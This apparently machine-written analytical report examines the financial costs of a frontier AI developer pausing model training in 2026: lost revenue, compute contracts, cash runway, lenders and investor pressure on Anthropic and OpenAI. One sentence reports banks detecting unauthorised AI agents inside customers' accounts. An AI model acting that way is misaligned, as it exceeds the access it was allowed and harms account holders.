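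*Anthropic* (2026), by investment researchers at PitchBook, argues that customers are more firmly attached than this suggests. It says the company's real protection is Claude Code, which customers have built into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software, so a rival with a better benchmark score would not easily displace it. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and that switching costs last longer.

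Evidence from Vercel, a platform for software developers, suggests that customers can change models quickly when switching is easy. Open models handled 13% of the text traffic there in April and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Developers apparently moved a lot of cheap, routine work to open models and kept paying for Claude where they thought it was worth the price. Large companies that have built Claude Code into their own systems would probably switch more slowly.

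A pause threatens a company's high prices, which depend on its models staying better than the free alternatives. If open models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, they would roughly match the company's best model four months into a pause. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, already sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5.

Falling prices suggest a similar time limit. Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak show that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, halving about every four months. The price of the best models has probably fallen more slowly, because the average also reflects customers switching to cheaper models. Even so, a company that left its model unchanged would probably have to cut its price well within six months.

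### What a short delay costs

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough calculation for a company of its size. For illustration, the examples below assume that revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter and would grow by 45% a quarter without a pause, slightly less than Anthropic's did in the summer.

Suppose a pause makes every later product 11 days late, the length of OpenAI's September pause. Revenue on any later date is then what it would otherwise have been 11 days earlier. If *g* is growth per quarter, *d* is the delay in days and a quarter has 91 days, revenue falls below its original path by this fraction:

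1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*/91)

With 45% growth, an 11-day delay reduces revenue by 4.4%, or about $1.1 billion in a quarter when the company would have earned $24.7 billion. The gap stays at 4.4% in later quarters, so the loss in dollars grows with the company until it catches up. It might catch up by skipping an intermediate version or finishing the next model sooner than planned.

The formula assumes that all growth comes from new products. If half of the growth would have happened anyway, because customers keep finding new uses for the models they have, the gap is about 2.2%. On the other hand, the formula leaves out competition. A rival may launch a better product during the 11-day delay, and some customers will have switched by the time the delayed product arrives. The delay can also be longer than the pause if restarting takes time.

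### What a standstill costs

In a longer pause, revenue might stop growing. If the company's revenue would have been $24.7 billion in the next quarter and $35.7 billion in the one after, but is instead $17 billion in each, it forgoes about $26 billion, even though its accounts would show no fall in sales.

The $26 billion covers only the two quarters of the pause. If growth then resumes at 45%, the company is still two quarters behind. It earns $24.7 billion in the following quarter instead of $51.8 billion, which costs it another $27 billion.

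Revenue could also shrink by, say, 10% a quarter, to $15.3 billion in one quarter and $13.8 billion in the next. The total would be about $5 billion less than if sales had held steady, and $31 billion less than on the original path. Losing one of the largest customers each quarter could cause a decline of about this size, as could cutting prices by 20% a quarter, even if customers used the model 12% more each quarter.

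The next table varies the growth that the company would have had without a pause.

| Growth per quarter without a pause | Revenue lost to an 11-day delay | Revenue lost to a three-month delay | Revenue forgone if sales are flat for two quarters | Revenue forgone if sales fall 10% a quarter for two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | 2% | 17% | $11 billion | $16 billion |
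| 45% | 4% | 31% | $26 billion | $31 billion |

How much revenue a pause costs depends much more on how fast the company would have grown than on whether its sales hold steady or slip. That growth is hard to know. ZeroHedge's monthly estimates for August and September imply growth of about 11–21% a quarter. But a person at Anthropic's investor meeting told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, according to Business Standard. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the run rate at about $74 billion after the third quarter, so reaching $110 billion would take growth of nearly 50% in about three months.

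The highest estimates are the least reliable for long pauses. At 45% growth a quarter, a company's revenue more than quadruples in a year, which would bring Anthropic's to $75 billion a quarter. Few investors would count on that, so it would be misleading to treat the whole difference as revenue lost to a year-long pause.

Assuming two flat quarters is probably too pessimistic for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI's sales rose after its summer pauses, although by less than the press first reported. According to Asianet Newsable, the Financial Times later put OpenAI's annualised revenue nearer $50 billion than $70 billion. That is still about 25% more than the $40 billion reported in mid-August, though the launch of GPT-6 Astra contributed to the increase.

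### What could make up for some of the loss?

The chips that a training pause frees are worth most to a company short of computing capacity, as Anthropic seems to have been. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, even though such capacity cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead.

The gain could be large if enough customers are waiting. Baker, the investor, says 75% of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to training. If so, Anthropic spent only about $2.5 billion of its roughly $10 billion third-quarter computing and infrastructure budget on serving customers, and earned almost $7 of revenue for each of those dollars. Moving a tenth of the training capacity to customers could then add about $5 billion of revenue a quarter, or $10 billion over a two-quarter pause.

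That is close to a best case. Baker's figure is one investor's claim, and slow growth in August and September suggests that many customers already had all the capacity they wanted. A release hold would also free much less computing capacity.

The company can also release cheaper models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Sol. A half-price model needs twice the usage to earn the same revenue, and some buyers will switch to it from the company's more expensive models. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut, as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. But 赵 cites data from Ramp showing that spending has been flat at best even though usage is growing quickly. If that holds more widely, cheap models will fill only part of the gap.

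Finally, some buyers may prefer a cautious supplier. Rijo reports that Anthropic tells investors businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. Major American banks have detected unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts, according to an Axios report cited by The New Republic. A bank worried about such agents might stay with a developer that holds back an unreliable model.

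There is little evidence yet that this preference brings in much money. Anthropic has an interest in telling investors that safety sells, but it warns them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A customer can value caution and still buy the better model. The preference is most likely to help during a release hold, when the customer already has a model that works and the one it is waiting for is known to misbehave.

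## Could a paused company keep paying for its computing?

Anthropic has enough cash to pay for its computing through a pause of many months. It would have more difficulty later, because the capacity it has already ordered should roughly triple its quarterly computing bill within a few years, and it needs much higher revenue to cover that. OpenAI has less financial leeway, since it expected to use up its cash in about three years even without a pause.

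### Why the bills keep coming

Stopping a training run saves little money at first, because the company must still pay for the computing it has committed to buy. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a company that orders too little computing capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. A long pause could push the company into that scenario or a worse one.

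Most of Anthropic's computing bill is for work that a pause might stop. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. The part it could quickly give up is the capacity it rents at short notice, which made up about half of its computing bill in the third quarter. If it stopped training, it could let some of those rentals lapse and serve customers from its long-term capacity.

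### What Anthropic has and what it owes

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.7 billion in total. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, as thezvi points out, so it had used only about $9 billion in five years. The balance was still about $132 billion at the end of September.

The company then raised $91.6 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, according to Anthropic (2026). That brings its total to about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and anything it has spent since September. It can also borrow up to $15 billion from a group of banks.

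Most of Anthropic's largest computing contracts set a minimum payment. According to Mint's *Explained*, the company must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the difference. Only a serious breach by Amazon would release it. Google has similar terms, with a minimum of $121.3 billion by July 2033, and Microsoft is owed at least $44.9 billion by May 2033. Anthropic also leases chips through Broadcom, which helps design them for Google. Rent on these five-year leases totals about $161.2 billion, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

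The contract with SpaceX's AI arm is much easier to leave. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At full capacity the contract costs about $37 billion a year, compared with an average minimum of $11 billion a year for Amazon, so cancelling it would save a paused company a great deal. But SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with Anthropic, could also cancel while Anthropic still needs the chips to serve its customers.

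### Why the published totals differ so much

Press reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $417 billion and more than $900 billion. The estimates vary partly because the company signed many contracts during 2026 and partly because the reports count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Fortune, from the prospectus | Signed agreements with several suppliers |
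| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September, from a confidential draft | Six suppliers, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, from the prospectus | The $417 billion plus Google chips expected in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the S-1 of 26 October | Every deal the filing names, plus the same Google chips |
| $895.4 billion | Amended S-1 of 2 November | All signed purchases and leases, without those Google chips |
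| $900.9 billion | Amended S-1 of 10 November | The same, updated |

The lowest figure, $417 billion, fits the middle of 2026 better than the end of 2025, which is the date Fortune gave it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Tom's Hardware puts minimum purchase commitments at only about $55 billion at the end of 2025, excluding leases, and at $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026.

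CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's AI arm and the chipmaker AMD that add up to the $518 billion. About 80% of that total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, and the first four suppliers account for almost exactly that share. The rest was the SpaceX contract, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and an AMD agreement with no fixed price.

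Anthropic's first public S-1 left the company's total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned that MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending. Anthropic's later total is higher, even though it excludes $125–150 billion of Google chips. More than $200 billion must therefore come from deals missing from the Tom's Hardware list.

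About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion isn't firm, either, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so is spread over almost 20 years. For a pause, the payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and expects $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030.

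### How long the cash would last

A company's runway is the time until its cash runs out:

runway = cash / (costs − revenue)

Costs and revenue are both per quarter here, so the answer is in quarters. If revenue covers costs, the cash doesn't run out.

Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion. That implies costs of about $15 billion. If a pause halved revenue to $8.4 billion and costs stayed the same, the company would lose $6.6 billion a quarter. If it started with $237 billion, the cash would last about 36 quarters, or nine years. That starting figure allows for fees and recent spending, and excludes the $12 billion the company got for extra shares after the listing.

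The 11% margin is flattering, but correcting it would not change this much. In its amended accounts, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of about −3%. The main difference is a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, as Rijo reports. Adding that back gives a margin of about 8%, so the 11% figure must also exclude roughly $0.4 billion of other costs, perhaps employees' pay in shares. Excluding non-cash charges from a runway is reasonable, but an operating margin also leaves out the full price of equipment when a company buys it outright. If costs were $15.5 billion, the cash would last 33 quarters.

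Anthropic's computing costs are due to rise, and overlooking this is the bigger mistake. Computing and infrastructure cost the company about $10 billion in the third quarter, and everything else cost about $5 billion. The $70.7 billion due over the next year averages $17.7 billion a quarter. The remaining $381 billion, due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, averages about $29 billion a quarter. The table adds $5 billion a quarter of other costs to each figure.

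| What happens | Costs per quarter | Revenue per quarter | How long $237 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs don't rise, revenue halves | $15 billion | $8.4 billion | 36 quarters |
| Costs rise for the first year only, revenue halves | $22.7 billion | $8.4 billion | 17 quarters |
| Costs rise as contracted, revenue halves | $22.7 billion, then $34.3 billion | $8.4 billion | 11 quarters |
| Costs rise as contracted, revenue stays flat | $22.7 billion, then $34.3 billion | $16.8 billion | 16 quarters |
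| Costs rise as contracted, revenue stops | $22.7 billion, then $34.3 billion | None | 8 quarters |

The estimated runway has fallen from nine years to less than three. These figures are rough, and some of the errors make the runway look too short. Anthropic pays fees to the companies that resell Claude, so some of its other costs would fall along with its sales. It could also cancel the SpaceX contract. If the published totals include that contract in full, cancelling it as early as possible would add about three or four quarters to the 11-quarter runway.

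When trading opened in November, Amodei said the listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic can afford to keep that promise for a while. Even on the 11-quarter path, a six-month pause in the first year would use only about $29 billion, an eighth of the cash.

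Anthropic would still have to pay for the new capacity after the pause ended. It has to double its revenue to cover costs of $34.3 billion a quarter. That would take about seven quarters at 10% growth a quarter, or nine if revenue stayed flat for two quarters. Even without a pause, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then start slipping back into losses (Yahoo Finance, cited by Infobae).

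### OpenAI's narrower margin

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history, though some of the money depended on agreements with particular partners. The company expected to spend all of it within three years, assuming it met ambitious revenue targets, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. On that forecast, it would have to raise more money before 2030 even if it never paused.

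The article also described a disagreement inside OpenAI over how much computing to buy. The company had signed up for about $600 billion of future spending, mostly because Altman believed a shortage of computing was the main limit on its growth. Then ChatGPT's growth slowed. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and early in 2026 it missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers to Anthropic. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told other executives she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Directors looked more closely at the data-centre deals and questioned Altman's efforts to get still more capacity.

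In a joint statement, Altman and Friar called any suggestion that they were divided or pulling back on computing "ridiculous", but they didn't say that the company could pay for its computing if growth disappointed. The Journal's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how serious the disagreement was. In a memo to investors, OpenAI argued that Anthropic's caution had been a failure to foresee demand.

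OpenAI's financial position has probably improved since April. Its revenue rose sharply over the summer, and in November it raised another $11 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Even so, the April forecast implies that it uses about $10 billion of cash a quarter when things go well. If a pause cost it half of its current annual revenue of about $50 billion, it would use more than $16 billion a quarter, and $122 billion would last about seven quarters. That estimate is optimistic, because the forecast assumed that revenue would grow and OpenAI has already spent part of the money.

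### Google and Meta

Google and Meta don't face the same limit, because their advertising income could support them through a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* explains that they also have the money and borrowing record to buy chips and build data centres themselves, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. During a pause, Google and Meta could use some of the idle chips to run their advertising businesses.

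Google could go further and rent its spare chips to other companies through its cloud business. Anthropic already owes it an average of more than $16 billion a year. If Google paused its own frontier training, its rivals would in effect help pay for the pause. GM's treatment of Cruise shows that a rich parent company can still lose patience and stop paying, even when it could afford to continue.

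### What could bring the limit forward

A company can get into trouble long before its cash reaches zero. Anthropic doesn't buy most of its chips outright. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, by Epoch AI (2026), describes its first large deal with Broadcom. A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

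This protection makes lenders less likely to panic during a pause. It also means Anthropic could lose chips it needs to serve customers if it postponed rent payments.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help with its lease payments. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the increase would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price, which would give it about 18% more shares than at full price. These terms are particularly bad for a company that pauses, because a pause could make it miss the revenue conditions just when it needs the loan.

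Other suppliers attach conditions to their funding too. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in stages, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Google and AMD tie some of their funding to leases or to the installation of their equipment. A paused company that delayed new chips to save money could therefore lose the funding tied to them.

Credit ratings affect how much all this borrowing costs. One agency, KBRA, rates Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, the level at which many pension funds and insurers are allowed to lend. Bond investors expect the three largest agencies to reach a similar view, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Even without a pause, lenders have been wary enough that some of the riskiest debt in Anthropic's chip deals has traded at yields above 10%, although Epoch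 AI reports that the equivalent part of the first Broadcom deal pays 8.5%.

The banks behind Anthropic's credit line hold guarantees and claims on assets that they will release only if two of the three big agencies rate the company investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). A downgrade would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more cash, but wouldn't stop it from spending what it already has.

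Suppliers who own shares might be more patient than ordinary creditors. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offer price, so a 7% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost it as much as a year of the average minimum payment. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon might therefore do better to let it pay late than to force a default. But Amazon also sells its own models, and it would have to trust that the pause would end. A company planning a pause should try to get its suppliers' written agreement to late payment beforehand.

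### Can a company resell its idle capacity?

Demand for spare chips was strong in 2026. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that there was a "huge shortage" of the power and labour needed to meet demand for AI. Short-term capacity was so expensive that a paused company could in theory rent out its chips for more than it paid.

Anthropic would find it hard to resell much of its computing. It would probably need its suppliers' consent, and its biggest commitments are for Google's specialised chips. Andrew Giudici of KBRA says these are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers have software built for them. In the second Broadcom deal, worth $63 billion, Broadcom promised to pay the difference if a sale of the equipment brought in less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, which suggests that lenders took the risk of a low resale price seriously. Anthropic's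 Nvidia capacity would be easier to rent out, but some of it is in the SpaceX contract, which Anthropic could cancel instead.

If Anthropic managed to rent out, at cost, half of the capacity it uses for training and research, it would bring in about $5.9 billion a quarter over the next year, assuming that work still takes two-thirds of its computing. If its other revenue halved, that income would reduce its quarterly loss from $14.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

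A paused company could lease out its computing capacity, but the customers most likely to want that much are other AI developers. If the company paused because frontier training was dangerous, the lease would help its competitors do more of it. The company could restrict the lease to serving existing models, but that would free up the tenant's other chips for training. In a joint pause, leasing would be less harmful but also less profitable, because several companies would be looking for tenants at once and the biggest customers would have stopped training.

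The company could instead give the chips to its safety researchers. This brings in no money, but it costs nothing extra if the company has to pay for the chips anyway and can't rent them out. Researchers could use them to test models for dangerous behaviour or to run the kind of monitoring that OpenAI added over the summer. They probably couldn't use all the chips right away, because they would need time to design enough experiments.

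## What can investors do to a company that pauses?

Shareholders can't take back money they have invested in a company, and they can rarely order it to resume training. But they can refuse to invest more, mark down its shares, vote against its directors or sue it. How much this hurts the company depends mostly on how soon it needs new money and who controls the votes.

### Refusing new money

Frontier developers are used to raising money often. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and then far more by listing its shares in November. It now has enough cash that investors refusing to provide more would not hurt it for a year or two, even if a pause reduced its sales. OpenAI would be hurt sooner, because it expected to spend the $122 billion from its March round within three years.

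One investor's refusal also matters little if others are waiting to invest. Before Anthropic's listing, buyers asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Some of this demand was probably inflated, since investors who expect to get only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want. These buyers were also investing in a company that was releasing models quickly, and demand could be much weaker once a pause began. A company that may need to pause should therefore raise money first.

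Some investors promise money in instalments and can withhold later ones if the company misses a target. Augment reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it in instalments of this kind. The $15 billion that Amazon has tied to targets for computing capacity is only about 6% of the cash Anthropic has raised and kept. Anthropic could also stop training models and still meet these targets, as long as it kept installing chips. A target for revenue or the release of a new model would be more dangerous, because the pause could make the company miss it.

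### Marking down and selling the shares

Investors can lower a company's valuation without taking any money from it. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that valuations of Anthropic ranged from $2 trillion in the summer of 2026 to the $1.1 trillion that some on Wall Street suggested during the autumn sell-off. The company listed at about $1.5 trillion, and its bank balance was the same at each of these valuations.

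When a company issues new shares at a lower valuation, it has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. If a company worth $1.5 trillion sells $30 billion of new shares, the buyers get about 2% of it, or about 4% if a pause has halved its value. Existing shareholders would dislike this, but it would not threaten the company's survival. A low valuation would be much worse for a company that was nearly out of cash and had to raise a sum that was large relative to its value.

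A simple calculation gives an idea of how far a pause ought to reduce a company's value. Suppose the pause postpones all its future profits by *t* years and changes nothing else. If investors require an annual return of *r*, the value falls by this fraction:

1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*t*)

With a required return of 15%, a three-month delay reduces a company's value by 3.4%, or about $51 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. An 11-day delay reduces it by 0.4%, or about $6 billion. The real loss would be larger, because the company would still have to pay for computing during the pause and some customers would move to rivals for good. If its shares fell by 30% on the news of a three-month pause, most of the fall would come from investors' fear that it could never catch up, not from the delay itself. Managers could reduce that fear somewhat by explaining what they needed to fix and how far their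 other work had progressed.

Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, but the buyer pays them, so the company loses no cash. Selling can still move the share price, and because Anthropic's offering covered only about 8% of its outstanding shares, a small group of determined sellers could move it a lot.

Index funds would be a steadying influence, since they hold whatever shares are in a stock market index and their managers can't sell just because they dislike a pause. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). This presumably means 30% of the shares available for trading.

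A fall in the share price mainly hurts people whose wealth or pay is in shares, including those who decide whether to pause. Anthropic's seven founders were worth a combined $166 billion after the first day of trading, according to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*. They had sold only about $2 billion of shares in the offering, so a 10% fall would cost them roughly $17 billion. This gives founders a financial reason to dislike a pause, even if they can outvote every investor.

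### Voting

At many listed companies, unhappy shareholders could replace the directors who approved a pause. Anthropic's shareholders can't do this because the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Business partners that own shares mostly hold non-voting ones. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* quotes the filing's warning that this structure could produce decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests and business performance".

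Founder control protects a pause only if the founders want it. Investors who wanted more caution than the founders would have the same difficulty getting their way. They could try to enforce the agreement that governs the trust, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them throughout the case. Someone who first bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027 and would probably need shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

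### Suing over disclosure

To sue over a pause under American securities law, shareholders have to show that the company misled them, not just that it paused. The Securities Act of 1933 makes this fairly easy for shares sold in a public offering. Buyers can claim damages if the registration statement (in Anthropic's case, the S-1) contained an important falsehood or was misleading because of what it left out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made after the listing, they usually have to prove intent or recklessness, which is much harder.

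If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because of a problem it should have disclosed, buyers in the offering could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion if every share sold in the offering qualified. Companies usually settle such cases for a small fraction of the maximum, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall.

Lawsuits are a poor way to end a pause because a case can take years, and by then the company will probably have resumed training. The threat of a lawsuit has more effect on what executives say and do before the pause. Once they have decided to hold back a model, it would be risky for them to promise investors revenue from it or to sell their own shares before announcing the decision.

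### What Anthropic's risk warnings do

Anthropic warned investors that caution might make its models improve more slowly than those of "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", Yeni Şafak reports. An earlier draft also called safety work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing in a sample week in July.

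American law requires companies to tell investors about the main risks, and companies have good reason to list too many. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. But Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

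The warning makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic hid the cost of caution. It can also help protect the company's forecasts, because a 1995 law shields forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary statements. The law excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering, so for those Anthropic would have to rely on an older doctrine under which courts read a forecast together with the warnings around it. Now that the company is listed, the law can cover its new forecasts. If it predicted strong sales in January and decided in March to pause, its warnings would help its defence.

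They would help much less if Anthropic had already decided on the pause when it made the forecast. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court in San Francisco let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on these grounds. Alphabet had left its general warnings about security unchanged after finding a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' data. It later settled for $350 million. Anthropic has some protection against a similar claim because it publicly disclosed its summer halt in RL training before it listed.

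The warning doesn't authorise or require a pause, and it doesn't stop investors from selling. It may not have prepared them for a long pause, because the rest of the filing gives them less reason to expect one. Anthropic also told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, and thezvi thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### OpenAI waited and Anthropic listed

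*OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public that year because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised" time to do so. He wanted OpenAI to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

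Safety can't have been the only reason OpenAI delayed its listing. Ma notes that the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. The main consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. Waiting also let OpenAI see how investors received Anthropic. Altman said in November that OpenAI would go public "at some point", according to WGCU.

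Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, above its initial range of $70–78. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, and the founders owned 23.6 million of those shares, according to Anthropic (2026). The banks then bought another 147 million shares from the company, bringing the total raised to $93.5 billion.

The case for staying private is that a company has to persuade far fewer people. Its managers can explain a safety problem to a few large investors in confidence, including details that would help hackers if they became public. It also has no public share price for employees to watch fall on the day it announces a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" when he described the safety work ahead (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

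Private investors can still exert a lot of pressure, because a company that needs to raise money from them every few months has to keep them happy. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the blogger itbb points out that private ownership didn't preserve Anthropic's original commitment to pause. Anthropic published the commitment in 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, and was still private in February 2026, when it withdrew the commitment and raised $30 billion. The timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change, and competition from other developers could explain it just as well.

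The case for listing is that it raises permanent capital, money the company never has to repay. With enough cash, Anthropic can continue a pause even if its share price falls. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Anthropic could also choose its first shareholders to some extent. Its bankers told investors that existing backers would get priority, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, although those backers can later sell to anyone.

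However, money from selling shares privately is just as permanent. OpenAI doesn't have to return its $122 billion either, so how much cash a company has when it pauses matters more than where it raised the money. Listing helps because the public market is so large. Few private investors could have supplied $93.5 billion at once, even with the strong demand of 2026.

Investors expect a great deal in return for that money. Soon after the listing, they valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. The investment bank Oppenheimer forecasts revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. That is nearly eight times those sales. Amodei seems to understand the danger of such high expectations. He told an audience that the best advice he had received about listing was "Never let your company be worth a single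 dollar more than it’s really worth."

On balance, Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI to ignore its investors during a pause of several months, because it has more cash and its founders control the ordinary votes. But it is more exposed to a sudden loss of confidence among its staff, who can now see its share price every day. If OpenAI raised as much money privately, it might have the better arrangement.

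### Does a listing make companies short-sighted?

Critics of stock markets usually complain that they reward executives for good results this quarter at the expense of later years. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies, and interviewed another 20. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to meet one, even if this cost the company a little value. These answers may differ from what the executives actually did.

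*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared actual investment by listed American firms with that of private firms of similar size in the same industry from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested 6.8% of their assets each year, against 3.7% for the listed firms, and raised investment more when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits the complaint about short horizons. The data covered physical investment and acquisitions but not research spending, which matters more to an AI developer.

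Firms that list may differ from firms that don't in ways that matching misses. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) reduces this problem by studying about 1,800 innovative American firms that filed to list between 1985 and 2003, some of which withdrew. Firms were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed, and such a fall had little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to estimate that listing reduced citations per patent, a measure of an invention's importance, by about 40%. Firms that listed did not produce noticeably fewer patents. Many of their best inventors left, and the firms bought more technology from outside.

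Newer studies are more favorable to stock market listing. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used American tax returns, which cover far more private companies and include research spending. It found that listed firms invested more relative to their physical assets than similar private firms did, largely because they spent more on research. *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) found that listed firms produced more and better patents than private ones in industries that rely on outside money. Listing brought no clear advantage in industries that could pay for their own research.

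Frontier AI relies on outside money more than almost any other industry, so Acharya and Xu's result probably applies to it best. It suggests that listing on a stock exchange could help a developer fund long projects. But these researchers measured investment and invention, and none of them studied a company that deliberately slowed down. Anthropic is also much larger than the firms they studied. The founders' control protects its managers from dismissal by shareholders, and the risk of dismissal is one of the main reasons managers chase quarterly results.

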